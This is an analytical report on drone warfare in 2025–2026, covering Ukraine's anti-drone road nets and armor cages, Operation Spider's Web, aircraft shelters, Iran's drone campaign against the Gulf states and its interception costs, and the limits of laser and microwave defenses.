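The totals in the table are Defense Ministry figures reported in Censor.NET's *Defense Ministry says over 534 km of anti-drone protection installed in 2025*, Ukrainska Pravda's *Over 1,170 km of anti-drone road protection installed in frontline oblasts* (2026), Ukrinform's *Over 1,560 kilometers of anti-drone protection deployed since the start of the year* (2026) and Finance.ua's *Ukraine has installed over 2,200 km of anti-drone protection on roads*. The October total adds Ukrinform's figure for 2026 to the 2025 total.

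| Date | Roads covered | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 534 km | Censor.NET |
| Mid-May 2026 | over 1,170 km | Ukrainska Pravda |
| Start of October 2026 | about 2,100 km | Ukrinform |
| November 2026 | over 2,200 km | Finance.ua |

Ukraine will miss its target by a long way. Early in 2026 the ministry promised, in *Ukraine to equip another 4,000 km of roads with anti-drone protection*, to protect another 4,000 kilometers of road by the end of the year. Crews averaged just under 6 kilometers a day through September and would need more than 26 a day after that to meet the target. The ministry's announced speeds are also higher than its totals imply. For February it reported a pace of 12 kilometers a day but a total of 125 kilometers, or 4.5 a day, so 12 was probably the pace on the best days.

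The nets also arrived late in some places. Kharkiv region got only about 5 of the 534 kilometers built in 2025. By May 2026, most Russian attack drones in one part of that region were guided by fiber-optic cable, so jammers on the trucks were of little use against them.

A regional official in Kherson put the price of netting there at about $40,000 per kilometer, according to Euromaidan Press' *Drones hunt anything that moves near front*. About 33 fiber-optic drones cost that much in 2025, and a kilometer of net roughly pays for itself if it saves one good truck. But a government plan to protect 600 kilometers of road would cost $300 million, or $500,000 per kilometer, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine plans anti-drone protection for 600 km of frontline roads*. That is more than 12 times the Kherson price, so the plan presumably covers sturdier structures or other work along the roads.

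Nets need constant repair. In February 2026, crews restored 55 kilometers of damaged structures, between 7 and 10 percent of those standing at the start of the month. If that rate held all year, and repairs cost as much as new netting, annual upkeep would cost about as much as building the nets did. February's weather was bad, so this estimate is probably too high.

It is hard to say how many vehicles the nets have saved. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says they have made military movement significantly safer, but checking this would require loss figures for the same roads before and after the nets went up. Comparing netted roads with open ones would mislead, because Ukraine covers the most dangerous roads first. The best indirect evidence is that both armies keep paying for nets. Russia's deputy defense minister said in August 2026 that his forces had built more than 1,800 kilometers of covered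 road, over 800 of them that year (Kazakov, 2026, *Russian military has created over 1,800 km of anti-drone corridors*). Ukraine made route protection a national priority in a strategy that runs through 2028 (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine makes its anti-drone road nets a national standard*).

A drone that explodes on a net leaves a hole for another to fly through, and fire, artillery or a glide bomb can bring down a whole stretch. Drones also wait where the net ends, since every truck has to come out there. Russia uses 2,500 to 2,700 drones a week in Kherson region, so it can use some just to make holes. Defense Minister Fedorov said Russian drones also attack repair teams, which keeps the holes open longer.

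The length of road that needs netting grows with the range of the drones. Suppose Ukraine has one main supply road for every 10 kilometers of a 1,000-kilometer front. Covering each road to a depth of 20 kilometers would take 2,000 kilometers of netting, close to what Ukraine has now. Protecting the roads from drones with 50-kilometer cables, which Russia was flying in Kharkiv region in 2026, would take 5,000 kilometers.

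### From cages to turtle tanks

Some Russian tanks had slatted metal roofs when they crossed into Ukraine in February 2022. Their crews probably hoped to stop missiles that dive onto a tank's thin top armor. The roofs did little against the American Javelin, which carries two charges so that the first can clear the way for the second. Cages were more useful against FPV drones, and both armies put them on tanks, trucks and artillery. Israel added similar roofs to its tanks in Gaza in 2023.

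An anti-tank drone usually carries a shaped charge, in which the explosive squeezes a metal cone into a thin, very fast jet. The jet pierces armor best when the charge goes off a few times its diameter away. Farther out, the jet stretches and breaks up, so a cage has to stop the drone well short of the armor. A screen too close to the hull may not reduce the jet's penetration, and may even increase it. A cage can also damage the fuse before it sets off the charge, or tangle the propellers.

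In spring 2024, Russian troops west of Donetsk began attacking in tanks covered by a sheet-metal shed that enclosed the turret and most of the hull. The vehicles became known as turtle tanks. Later versions had steel rods or frayed cable sticking out to catch drones farther from the hull.

The shell helps a turtle tank survive more drones, and its weight is tolerable. Sixty square meters of steel 5 millimeters thick weighs about 2.4 tonnes, plus the frame, on a tank of about 45 tonnes. The bigger drawbacks are that the tank is slow and the crew can see little except what is straight ahead. On many turtle tanks the turret can barely turn, so the gun is nearly useless. Russian units mostly used them to lead a column through mines or to carry infantry to the Ukrainian positions.

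A cage raises the cost of destroying a tank, but rarely by enough to deter the attacker. Jajcay's team hit its target on 43 percent of flights, at about $500 a flight, or about $1,200 a hit. If a cage stopped half of those hits from doing damage, each effective hit would cost about $2,300, still far less than a tank worth a few million dollars. The cage helps more when the attacker is short of pilots or drones, because at that rate each tank takes twice as many flights. It also gives the crew time to reach cover or get out.

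### Concrete around transformers

Ukraine's electricity grid depends on autotransformers, large machines that connect high-voltage lines of different voltages and can take a year or more to replace. The government planned three levels of protection:

- Level I is sandbags and gabions (wire cages full of stones), which shield important equipment from fragments.
- Level II is a concrete structure around an autotransformer, which should withstand a strike by an attack drone.
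- Level III is a much larger permanent building, which should withstand a direct hit by a single missile.

A substation can cover several dozen hectares, so Ukraine planned levels II and III only for the equipment that is hardest to replace. This is sensible because an autotransformer takes up a tiny part of the site. A drone that lands there at random will almost certainly miss it, and sandbags are enough to stop most of the fragments. The concrete is meant to stop drones aimed at the transformer. But Russia has roughly doubled the weight of its heaviest Shahed warheads since the early models, so a structure that could stop a 50-kilogram warhead may not stop a 100-kilogram one.

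Ukraine has been slow to build fortifications for its energy facilities. In October 2025 the Accounting Chamber, the state auditor, found that most of them were unfinished and that the government had managed the program badly, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Protection of Ukraine's energy facilities is incomplete* (2025). The program received 29.97 billion of the 35.9 billion hryvnias planned for 2023 and 2024, about 83 percent, according to prm.ua's *Funds unused, protection incomplete*. That shortfall is too small to explain why most of the work was unfinished, so poor management probably mattered more.

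Energy Minister Denys Shmyhal later told parliament that Level I was complete at all priority sites. Level II work was continuing at 84 substations and 134 other critical elements, according to Ukrinform's *Second level of protection for energy facilities underway at over 210 sites*. The Ukrainian outlet NikCenter reported that 13 of the grid operator Ukrenergo's 19 contracts to protect substations in the south were still unfinished in October 2026.

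These reports count structures and contracts but contain little about how the structures held up when drones hit them. The auditor's findings concern spending and construction, so they are not evidence that the concrete fails. Ukraine's Cabinet of Ministers reported that inspectors had examined more than 11,600 damaged electricity facilities, but that number does not separate protected equipment from unprotected. Judging the shelters would require knowing how many protected transformers Russia hit and how many of those kept working. Ukraine has good reason to keep those numbers secret, since Russia could use them to choose targets and warheads.

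Even a shelter that works perfectly leaves the lines, switches and control rooms outside it exposed. Damage to them can cut power just as completely, but crews can usually repair it in days or weeks. Level II therefore does more to shorten blackouts than to prevent them.

### Operation Spider's Web

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's Security Service (SBU) attacked Russian bombers with small FPV drones launched from trucks parked near their bases. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) describes 18 months of planning, during which agents smuggled drones and explosives into Russia and hid them in wooden containers with roofs that opened by remote control. Ukraine says it used 117 drones. The SBU targeted five bases, but the drones meant for Ukrainka, in the Far East, exploded on the way.

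The drones took off behind Russia's border defenses and had only a short distance to fly, so the bases had little warning. Janes thinks the pilots may have steered them from Ukraine over Russia's own mobile networks. This may be one reason Russia shut down mobile internet far more often that month. The SBU said some drones lost the signal and continued along a preplanned route using AI, so a shutdown might not have stopped them all.

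Estimates of the damage differ widely. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'* gives a figure of 41 aircraft. US officials gave Reuters much lower numbers, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed*. The other estimates in the table rely largely on satellite images and video, and come from Janes, the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* and The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb*.

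| Source | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Security Service of Ukraine | 41 | most of the 41 |
| US officials, in bne IntelliNews | about 20 | 10–11 |
| Janes | 14, possibly 22 | 12 |
| Arms Control Association | no figure | about a dozen |
| The Insider | up to 23 | 15 |

A burned-out bomber is easy to see from space, so the number destroyed is probably close to 12, and 15 at most. The number damaged is less certain because the hole made by a small warhead may not show in satellite images. Janes identified 11 of the 12 destroyed aircraft as bombers, of types that Russia stopped making decades ago.

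In *The Ramifications of Ukraine's Drone Attack* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier compared about $35,000 worth of drones with $7 billion worth of aircraft, and asked why anyone would build more such planes. Both figures exaggerate Ukraine's return. The $7 billion matches Ukraine's claim for 41 aircraft, and 12 aircraft at the same average value would be worth about $2 billion. The $35,000 excludes the trucks, the smuggling and 18 months of work. Even if all of that cost $20 million, Ukraine destroyed aircraft worth about 100 times what it spent. But the bombers were parked in the open, so the raid supports putting roofs over aircraft more than it supports giving them up.

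Militarnyi's *Satellite Images Confirm Four More Tu-22M3 Bombers Destroyed at Belaya Air Base* places three of the destroyed bombers in hardened shelters, which seems to contradict this. But the Ukrainian caption on its satellite image labels the shelters caponiers, which at air bases are usually walls with no roof. Such walls protect an aircraft from the fragments of a nearby explosion, but not from a drone that comes from above.

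### Shelters and distance after the raid

Russia had started building aircraft shelters before Spider's Web. About ten were going up at Belbek in occupied Crimea in December 2024, according to TWZ's *Russia's Belbek Air Base In Crimea Is Getting Hardened Aircraft Shelters*. The shelters were sized for fighters. For its bombers, Russia had relied on blast walls, decoys, aircraft silhouettes painted on the concrete, and tires laid on the wings to confuse missiles that recognize targets by shape.

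Russia continued building shelters after the raid, on a larger scale. By July 2025, Khalino air base near Kursk had 10 earth-covered bunkers, 12 concrete shelters without earth cover and eight hangars, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Builds Protective Bunkers at Airbases* (2025). RFE/RL's *The Coverup* shows shelters in October 2026 on a part of Millerovo air base, less than 20 kilometers from Ukraine, where jets had been parked in the open five years earlier.

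The strongest of these shelters have steel frames with concrete on top. TWZ's *Russia Is Building Huge Protective Shelters For Its Strategic Bombers* says they could stop many kinds of drone but perhaps not a large cruise missile. Others are curved sheet metal and would probably stop only small drones. Any roof also hides whether an aircraft is inside. If half the shelters on a base are empty and the attacker cannot tell which, about half of its hits will destroy no aircraft.

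Bomber shelters have taken much longer. Work on them at Engels, a main bomber base, reportedly began in April 2025, and a satellite image showed 17 still under construction in June 2026. By November, Russia had probably moved almost all its strategic bombers, 10 Tu-160s and 37 Tu-95MSs, to Ukrainka instead, according to Defense Express' *Moving All 10 Tu-160s, 37 Tu-95MS Bombers to russia's Ukrainka Air Base*. The bombers apparently stand in the open there, beyond the reach of Ukraine's long-range drones.

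Keeping nearly the whole bomber fleet at Ukrainka protects it from drones flown from Ukraine but is the opposite of dispersal. Ukrainka was one of the five targets of Spider's Web and escaped attack because the truck carrying the drones had an accident on the road. If another truck got through, its drones could attack nearly the whole fleet at once. Ukrainka is about 5,400 kilometers from Engels, more than seven hours' flight for a Tu-95. Defense Express writes that Russia still needs Engels for its massed missile strikes, so the bombers have to keep coming back within range of drones flown from Ukraine.

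Fighters and other tactical aircraft cannot move that far from the front. *Russia hides military aircraft at civilian airports* (Levytska, 2026) reports that Russia has based some of them at civilian airfields. This spreads the aircraft over more sites but exposes civilians to attacks meant for the aircraft.

TWZ reports that there is a growing debate about shelters in Congress and the armed forces, but that the United States still invests in robust shelters for its combat aircraft only at a few forward bases. Drones recently swarmed over Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana while its B-52 bombers were parked outside.

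### What to protect when drones get through

Passive protection can reduce damage as much as a large improvement in air defense. If shelters and walls had halved the average damage from each drone that got through in May 2026, they would have reduced total damage as much as raising Ukraine's interception rate from 91.5 to 95.8 percent, above the Defense Ministry's goal of 95.

However, that would require protection at most of the places Russia might hit. Suppose an attacker has 100 equally valuable targets and the defender covers 20 of them, which halves the damage there. If the attacker chooses targets at random, total damage falls by 10 percent. If it attacks only the other 80, damage does not fall. Concrete shelters are easy to see on satellite images, so an attacker will usually know which targets to avoid. It therefore makes the most sense to cover things with no good substitute, such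 as an autotransformer that feeds a whole city or a bomber that nobody makes anymore.

Nets, walls and concrete roofs still protect against drones after a raid has used up the defenders' interceptors, and they need no warning or ammunition. Each hit weakens them, though, and the attacker can return before anyone repairs them. People are harder to protect this way than machines, because someone has to send them to the shelter in time, which did not happen at Tower 22.

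## Iran's drone campaign against the Gulf states in 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired drones and missiles at Israel and at all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC): Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The heaviest attacks lasted until a ceasefire on April 8. The Gulf states had spent tens of billions of dollars on American missile defenses over two decades but had bought far fewer cheap interceptor drones than Ukraine.

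### What the Emirati figures count

The UAE, about 100 kilometers from Iran at the closest point, received roughly half of the fire Iran aimed at the Gulf states. Until March 10, its Defense Ministry published running totals of drones detected, drones intercepted, and drones that fell inside the country. The table splits these totals into periods. The totals come from *Iran's Shahed retaliatory drone attacks raise new C-UAS questions for defence planners* (Butterworth-Hayes, 2026), *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026), *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (Breaking Defense, 2026), and *Six fatalities and 122 injuries reported as UAE intercepts missiles and drones* (Ata, 2026).

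| Period | Drones detected | Intercepted | Fell in the UAE | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 28 to March 1 | 541 | 506 | 35 | 93.5% |
| To March 3 | 271 | 249 | 22 | 91.9% |
| To March 8 | 610 | 587 | 23 | 96.2% |
| To March 10 | 53 | 43 | 10 | 81.1% |
| Total | 1,475 | 1,385 | 90 | 93.9% |

The opening attack did not saturate the UAE's defenses, which stopped more than nine in ten of the 541 drones. The UAE stopped the smallest share on March 10, when it detected only 35 drones and nine of them came down on its territory. One day is a small sample, but Iran may have found better routes by then, or the defending crews may have been saving ammunition.

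Over the same period the UAE detected 262 ballistic missiles and destroyed 241, or 92 percent, slightly below the rate for drones. Another 19 fell into the sea. The other two, 0.8 percent of the total, came down on land, compared with 6.1 percent of the drones. Unlike a drone, which can turn at any time, a ballistic missile follows a path that shows early on roughly where it will land, so crews may have let some of those 19 go.

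The most quoted Emirati figures are the totals of 2,256 drones and 537 ballistic missiles through April 8. The National's *Live updates* (2026) says the UAE intercepted all of these, but the state news agency's wording, in Aletihad's *UAE air defences engage 17 ballistic missiles, 35 UAVs* (2026), is that air defenses "engaged" them. The 2,256 figure is probably the number of drones detected, because the ministry's earlier running total counted detections. On March 11 the ministry reported 39 new drones and a total of 1,514, according to Arab Times' *UAE Intercepts 6 Ballistic Missiles, 7 Cruise Missiles and 39 Drones* (2026). Before that, it had detected 1,475 drones and intercepted 1,385, so the 39 were added to the number detected. If the interception rate stayed at 94 percent, the UAE stopped about 2,120 of the 2,256 drones and about 140 fell inside the country.

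The ministry did not explain why it stopped publishing the breakdown. Brian Carter of the American Enterprise Institute wrote on X that each interception Iran knows about "means one less interceptor for Iran to worry about." Without the breakdown, nobody outside the government can calculate an interception rate for the last four weeks. *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test* (Fainberg and Fadlon, 2026) puts the rates for drones and missiles consistently above 95 percent, higher than the ministry's own figures to March 10.

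Less data is available from the other Gulf states. Bahrain and Saudi Arabia published the number of drones they intercepted but not the number launched at them. Kuwait published both from March 6. Park's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* puts interception rates at 80 to 90 percent for the states that reported them, mainly the UAE and Kuwait. The Emirati rate was above that range, so the lower figures presumably come from Kuwait. It is unclear whether the national counts include drones that American forces shot down.

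The campaign was much smaller than Russia's. Iran launched 2,256 drones at the UAE in 40 days, about as many as Russia launched at Ukraine in nine days of May 2026.

### Which weapons stopped the drones

The Gulf states relied on helicopters, airplanes and short-range ground defenses against Iran's drones. Park writes that they and the United States generally did not use Patriot missiles, which cost millions of dollars each, against drones. Patriots were sometimes fired at Shaheds, as many accounts of the war describe. Fabian Hoffmann of the University of Oslo estimated that missile-defense systems stopped only 5 to 10 percent of the drones, according to The Economist's *$6m fireworks* (2026).

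The UAE's Apache attack helicopters were well suited to shooting down drones. *Apache, Merlin, Wildcats* (Harding, 2026) describes how an Apache finds a Shahed with its radar, closes to a few hundred meters and fires short bursts from a 30-millimeter cannon. At 300 km/h, it can catch a drone flying at 185 km/h and stay behind it until the gunner hits it. A fighter jet has to slow almost to its stalling speed and gets one pass before it must circle back. Emirati F-16s and Mirages also hunted drones, and General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, confirmed that American and allied fighters and attack helicopters were shooting them down.

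There is also good evidence that crews sometimes used the expensive missiles. Ukrainian officers sent to the Gulf told The Times that operators had fired up to eight Patriots at a single target, according to UNITED24 Media. They also described launches of SM-6 missiles, which are also expensive. The officers were promoting Ukraine's cheaper methods, but they had watched the crews at work.

Flying so many aircraft among drones and missiles was dangerous. On March 1, Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15E fighters that were chasing drones, according to Kyiv Post. A Ukrainian officer blamed "clear negligence." Analysts also suggested that Gulf crews often left their systems in automatic mode and took cover, while Ukrainian crews stay and control each shot. Two Emirati servicemen also died in a helicopter crash that the UAE attributed to a technical malfunction (The Aviationist (2026)).

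### What got through

The deadliest hit on American forces came on March 1, when a drone struck an operations center at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, killing six soldiers of an Army Reserve logistics command and injuring dozens more. The center was in a makeshift office space, according to CBS News. The port was a working civilian one more than 10 miles from the main Army base, and a satellite image showed the center's main building destroyed (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). In July, Democratic lawmakers opened an inquiry into whether the soldiers had adequate protection, because they doubted that the military's internal review was objective (The Philadelphia Inquirer). On August 5, a senator asked for the release of findings that the Army had shared with the families but not the public (Office of Senator Baldwin (2026)).

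The broadest count of hits comes from *The Eroding Shield* (Cicurel, 2026), a report for JINSA, a Washington think tank that promotes US–Israeli military cooperation. In roughly the first three weeks, Iran fired about 3,770 drones and 1,560 ballistic missiles at more than a dozen countries. Cicurel counts more than 180 drone hits and more than 90 missile hits.

Drones scored more hits than missiles mainly because Iran launched more of them. Dividing Cicurel's hits by launches gives a hit rate of about 4.8 percent for drones and 5.8 percent for missiles. In the Emirati figures, drones were far more likely than missiles to reach land. The two sets of figures are compatible because Cicurel includes Israel, where more than half of the missiles fired carried cluster warheads, which still scatter bomblets if an interceptor hits the missile too late. Cicurel also counts hits, whereas the Emirati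 figures count drones and missiles that reached land. The UAE alone reported that 90 drones had come down on its territory by March 10, half of Cicurel's total of drone hits for all countries combined almost two weeks later, so many of those 90 probably landed without hitting anything important.

Ships were much easier to hit than targets on land. Cicurel found that 14 of 26 known projectiles fired at vessels in the Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz hit. Patriots can protect a port but not every tanker, and the attacks effectively closed the strait, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes. Oil rose above $100 a barrel. Inside the Emirates, the country's defense may still have kept infrastructure and finance running with little disruption, as Fainberg and Fadlon say.

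Iran also increasingly targeted energy sites. It launched about six drones a day at Saudi Arabia during the first ten days and 29 a day from March 10 to 16, mostly toward oil fields and export facilities. Drones and missiles hit refineries, fuel tanks, ports and power stations around the Gulf. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026) also lists attacks on port infrastructure in Oman and repeated strikes aimed at Qatar's Al Udeid Air Base and nearby civilian aviation facilities. Airports closed for long periods even where no drone reached them.

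Successful interceptions also caused damage. On April 8, falling debris started fires at the UAE's Habshan gas complex, injured three people and stopped operations.

### Attacks on radars

According to Cicurel, Iran damaged radars or communications at seven US military sites. The damaged equipment included an early-warning radar at Al Udeid, worth about $1.1 billion, and a missile-defense radar in Jordan. Iran also struck a radar base in the UAE. Christoph Bergs, an air power analyst quoted in RUSI's *Trump is hailing his military success* (2026), saw a deliberate pattern in Iran's targeting of radars, communications and aircraft. Iran hit several of the sites more than once, which supports his view.

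Cicurel thinks drones probably reached several of these radars by flying too low for reliable detection. A Shahed takes about half an hour to cross 100 kilometers of water, but by the horizon formula given earlier, a radar 10 meters up can detect one flying at an altitude of 50 meters for only the last 14 minutes.

The large radars mainly track ballistic missiles, so a cheap drone that destroys one makes later missiles harder to stop. With a poorer track, crews have less time and may have to fire more interceptors at each missile. It is hard to show that losing radars led to more missile hits. The share of missiles hitting populated areas in Israel rose from 3 percent in the first two weeks to about 27 percent between March 13 and 22, but Cicurel attributes this mostly to cluster warheads and to Israel's decision to let some of the bomblets fall.

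### What the defense cost

The prices below come from Harding, The Economist and Defense One's *Fighter jets are downing Iranian drones* (2026), and exclude the cost of flying the aircraft.

| Weapon | Price per shot | Cost-exchange ratio against a $35,000 Shahed |
|---|---|---|
| APKWS guided rocket | $25,000–40,000 | 0.7–1.1 |
| Martlet, a British helicopter missile | $80,000 | 2.3 |
| AIM-9 air-to-air missile | about $400,000 | 11 |
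| AIM-120 air-to-air missile | about $1 million | 29 |
| Patriot | $3–6 million | 86–171 |

Firing even a few Patriots makes the whole defense expensive. If crews fire one $3 million Patriot at every twentieth drone, the average cost is $150,000 per drone, more than four times the price of a Shahed, even if the other kills cost nothing. If they fire a $6 million Patriot at every tenth drone, the average is $600,000.

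Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center made the best-known estimate of what each side spent in the first two days of attacks on the UAE. She put Iran's spending at $177 million to $360 million and the UAE's at $1.45 billion to $2.28 billion, according to Middle East Eye's *Iranian drones cost a fraction of air defences* (2026). She assumed that a ballistic missile costs $1 million to $2 million and a Shahed drone $20,000 to $50,000. At those prices, all 541 drones cost Iran $11 million to $27 million, and missiles accounted for the rest of its spending.

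For drones alone, Grieco estimated that the UAE spent $20 to $28 for every dollar Iran spent. This implies that the UAE spent $400,000 to $1.4 million per drone shot down, about the price of one air-to-air missile. Shooting down a drone with an Apache's cannon costs far less, so her ratio is probably too high if guns shot down many of the drones. But Hoffmann's share for missile-defense systems still implies that the UAE spent $4 to $17 on Patriots alone for every dollar Iran spent, so Iran had a large cost advantage on drones either way.

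By contrast, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March that his forces were spending much of their time shooting down $100,000 drones with $10,000 weapons. His drone price is higher than any of the others (Cicurel's is $50,000 to $70,000), and $10,000 would not buy even a guided rocket. Cannon fire and some interceptor drones could fit his description, but most of the missiles in the table could not.

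### The drain on interceptors

Defenders used far more Patriot interceptors against ballistic missiles than against drones. The Economist based its estimate on the 887 missiles and 2,581 drones that Gulf countries reported stopping by mid-March. Assuming two interceptors per missile and one for every 20 drones, the total is about 1,900 interceptors, of which about 130, or 7 percent, were used on drones. Assuming three per missile and one for every ten drones, the total is about 2,900 and the drones' share is 9 percent.

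The Economist put the cost at at least $5.1 billion. That matches the lower total if 90 percent of the interceptors were Patriots at $3 million each. Both totals leave out failed attempts, so the real number could be higher.

Ukraine's Defense Ministry claimed that Gulf countries fired 800 Patriot missiles in the first three days, more than the 600 it said Ukraine had used in four years. Ukrainian officials later said the figures covered only certain advanced Patriots. The Gulf number seems to have been an estimate, but The Economist found it plausible.

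Cicurel's estimates of how much each country had used by late March vary enormously:

| Country | Share of interceptors used |
|---|---|
| Bahrain | 87% of Patriots |
| UAE | about 75% of Patriots |
| Kuwait | about 75% of Patriots |
| Qatar | about 40% of Patriots |
| Saudi Arabia | about 10% of all types |

These estimates rest on guesses about secret stockpiles and about how many of the shots were American. According to a later paper from the Moshe Dayan Center (2026), the Gulf states had used some 80 percent of their PAC-3s, the advanced Patriot type, after five weeks. Even if the numbers are rough, they show a weakness in how the region organized its defense, since Bahrain could run out of interceptors while neighboring Saudi Arabia still had most of its own. Cicurel recommends letting the best-placed battery shoot, whichever country it belongs to.

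Iran eased the pressure on each country's defenses by spreading its fire over so many countries. Its attacks also shrank quickly. Caine said on March 10 that its use of one-way attack drones had fallen by 83 percent. American and Israeli bombing had destroyed many missile launchers, but a crew can launch a Shahed from a rail on a pickup truck and drive away, so bombing probably explains less of the fall in drone attacks than in missile attacks. Iran may have been saving its drones. The Gulf defenses never had to sustain the pace of interceptions of the first two days.

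Replacing even the roughly 1,700 Patriots in The Economist's lower estimate would take almost three years of production at the rate when the war began, 620 of the newest missiles a year. The United States planned to reach 2,000 a year in the early 2030s. Ukraine needs the same missiles against Russian ballistic missiles, and in August it was still urgently seeking more while American and Gulf stocks were depleted (Al-Monitor's *Factbox-What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026)).

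### What the defenders changed

Within about ten days, Gulf crews seemed to be reserving interceptor missiles for ballistic missiles and leaving drones to aircraft, according to Andreas Krieg of King's College London. The United States sent the region 10,000 Merops interceptor drones and at least five E-2D radar aircraft, which are harder to hit than a fixed radar. Britain sent Kuwait a short-range air defense system called Rapid Sentry (Janes).

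Ukraine had reportedly tried to sell the United States its counter-drone systems in 2025. After the war began, the United States asked for help, and Ukraine sent 228 specialists to Jordan, Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. President Zelensky hoped to receive Patriots in exchange, according to *Ukraine sends drone units to five Gulf countries* (bne IntelliNews, 2026). Gulf governments also asked Ukrainian manufacturers about buying interceptor drones (Aris, 2026, *Gulf states ask for Ukrainian interceptor drones as Patriot stocks dwindle*). But by August, the agreements between the governments were still memoranda that committed neither side to pay for anything.

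Nobody can say how much these changes improved the defense, because the UAE stopped publishing its interception rate just as the changes began. The Gulf states also lack the territorial depth that helps Ukraine, because many of their cities, ports and bases are close to the coast facing Iran.

### Attacks after the ceasefire

Iran kept attacking the Gulf on a smaller scale after April. Kuwait engaged 24 drones in one night in June and reported no casualties (Vasundharadevi, 2026, *Kuwait engages 24 Iranian drones in latest attack*). That month the head of the GCC said its members had intercepted more than 7,000 missiles and drones in all (Gulf Times, 2026, *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones*). Iran attacked Kuwait and Bahrain again in July while exchanging fire with the United States over the Strait of Hormuz (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026, *Kuwait, Bahrain Say Intercepted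 Iran Attacks*). Kuwait, Bahrain and Jordan reported more interceptions in early September (Alsaidi, 2026, *Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan intercept Iranian missile and drone attacks*).

Iran's attacks on the UAE slowed after early April. Al-Monitor's *Middle East war a boon for UAE defence giant with global ambitions* (2026) reports that Iran had aimed nearly 3,000 missiles and drones at the country by the end of August, and 2,819 of those had come by April 8. But on November 18, Saudi Arabia condemned new Iranian attacks on Bahrain, Kuwait and an Emirati oil tanker (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Condemns Iran Attacks on Bahrain, Kuwait, UAE Tanker* (2026)).

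Iran's drones are also improving. The wreckage the UAE displayed on March 3 included a jet-powered Shahed-238, and CSIS reports that another drone found there may have been a Russian-built Geran-2 with a Kometa antenna. Cooper has since said that his forces face more drones with jet engines, advanced sensors and electronic warfare equipment (Janes). Apaches and the older interceptor drones are too slow to chase a jet-powered Shahed.

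## Lasers and high-power microwaves

Lasers and microwave weapons run on electricity, so unlike the Gulf states' missile batteries, they can keep firing as long as they have power and cooling. Israel's lasers shot down about 40 drones in 2024, and lasers elsewhere have since made a few more confirmed kills. The best evidence for microwave weapons still comes from tests.

### How a laser destroys a drone

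A high-energy laser concentrates light on one spot on a drone until something there fails. It may burn through the skin or overheat the electronics inside. *Forget movie beams cutting off wings* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a new Ukrainian laser does the latter. The light arrives almost instantly, so the crew doesn't have to aim ahead of a fast drone. But the beam has to stay on the same spot, typically for about ten seconds with Britain's DragonFire, according to the Royal Navy's *Laser downs drones in successful trial of possible future naval weapon* (2024). Israel's Iron Beam follows its target with a thermal imager and corrects for distortion in the air with adaptive optics, according to Business Standard's *A laser dome* (2026).

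The beam spreads as it travels. At twice the distance it covers about four times the area, so heating the spot takes at least four times as long. Cloud, fog, smoke and dust also scatter the light, and thick cloud stops the beam completely. If haze removes half of the beam's power in each kilometer, an eighth is left after 3 kilometers, and heating that takes 6 seconds in clear air takes at least 48.

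Power and cooling limit how long a laser can fire. DragonFire reportedly has a 50-kilowatt beam. If a third of the electricity becomes light, the weapon draws 150 kilowatts and has to get rid of 100 kilowatts of heat, about as much as 50 room heaters produce. A warship can supply that power and cooling more easily than a truck can. If the cooling system can remove only half of the heat while the laser is firing, the laser has to be off for about half of a long raid.

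### How many drones one laser can stop

Suppose several drones arrive together and fly straight at a laser. The number it can stop is roughly

N = R / (v × t)

where R is the laser's range, v is the drones' speed, and t is the time it needs for each drone. With a range of 3 kilometers and 6 seconds per drone, a laser has 60 seconds to deal with drones flying at 50 meters a second (180 km/h), so it stops 10. At 150 meters a second (540 km/h), it has 20 seconds and stops 3.

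| Range | Time per drone | Stopped at 180 km/h | Stopped at 540 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 6 s | 3 | 1 |
| 3 km | 6 s | 10 | 3 |
| 3 km | 10 s | 6 | 2 |
| 10 km | 6 s | 33 | 11 |

These figures are illustrative and overstate the laser's performance. They assume that it heats a distant drone as quickly as a close one, which is especially unrealistic in the last row, and that it switches targets instantly. If switching took 2 seconds, the laser in the second row would stop 7 slow drones or 2 fast ones. The last drone it stopped would also fall very close to the laser.

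A laser doesn't run out of ammunition, but like any other weapon that engages drones one at a time, it can't stop them all if too many arrive at once. Jet engines make the drones faster, which cuts the time available to engage them to a third.

### How a microwave weapon works

A high-power microwave weapon sends out a strong burst of radio waves in a cone. The wiring in a drone picks up the burst, and the resulting currents disrupt or burn out its electronics. The weapon can also work against drones controlled through fiber-optic cable, because it doesn't depend on breaking a radio link. Cloud blocks a laser but barely weakens microwaves.

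A microwave beam 10 degrees wide is about 175 meters across at a distance of 1 kilometer, and every drone inside it receives the burst at once. At 2 kilometers the beam is twice as wide but the burst is a quarter as strong, so delivering the same strength at double the range takes four times the power. The burst can also disrupt friendly electronics. Epirus' *Leonidas Family Product Brief* (2024) says the company's Leonidas weapon can disable a single drone in a crowded space or many across a wide area.

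A drone keeps moving after its electronics fail. If it stops flying at a height of 100 meters, it takes about 4.5 seconds to fall, ignoring lift and air resistance. In that time it travels about 225 meters forward if it was flying at 180 km/h, or 680 meters at 540 km/h. A weapon with a range of only 1 kilometer may therefore have to be placed some distance in front of whatever it protects.

### Israel's kills and announcements

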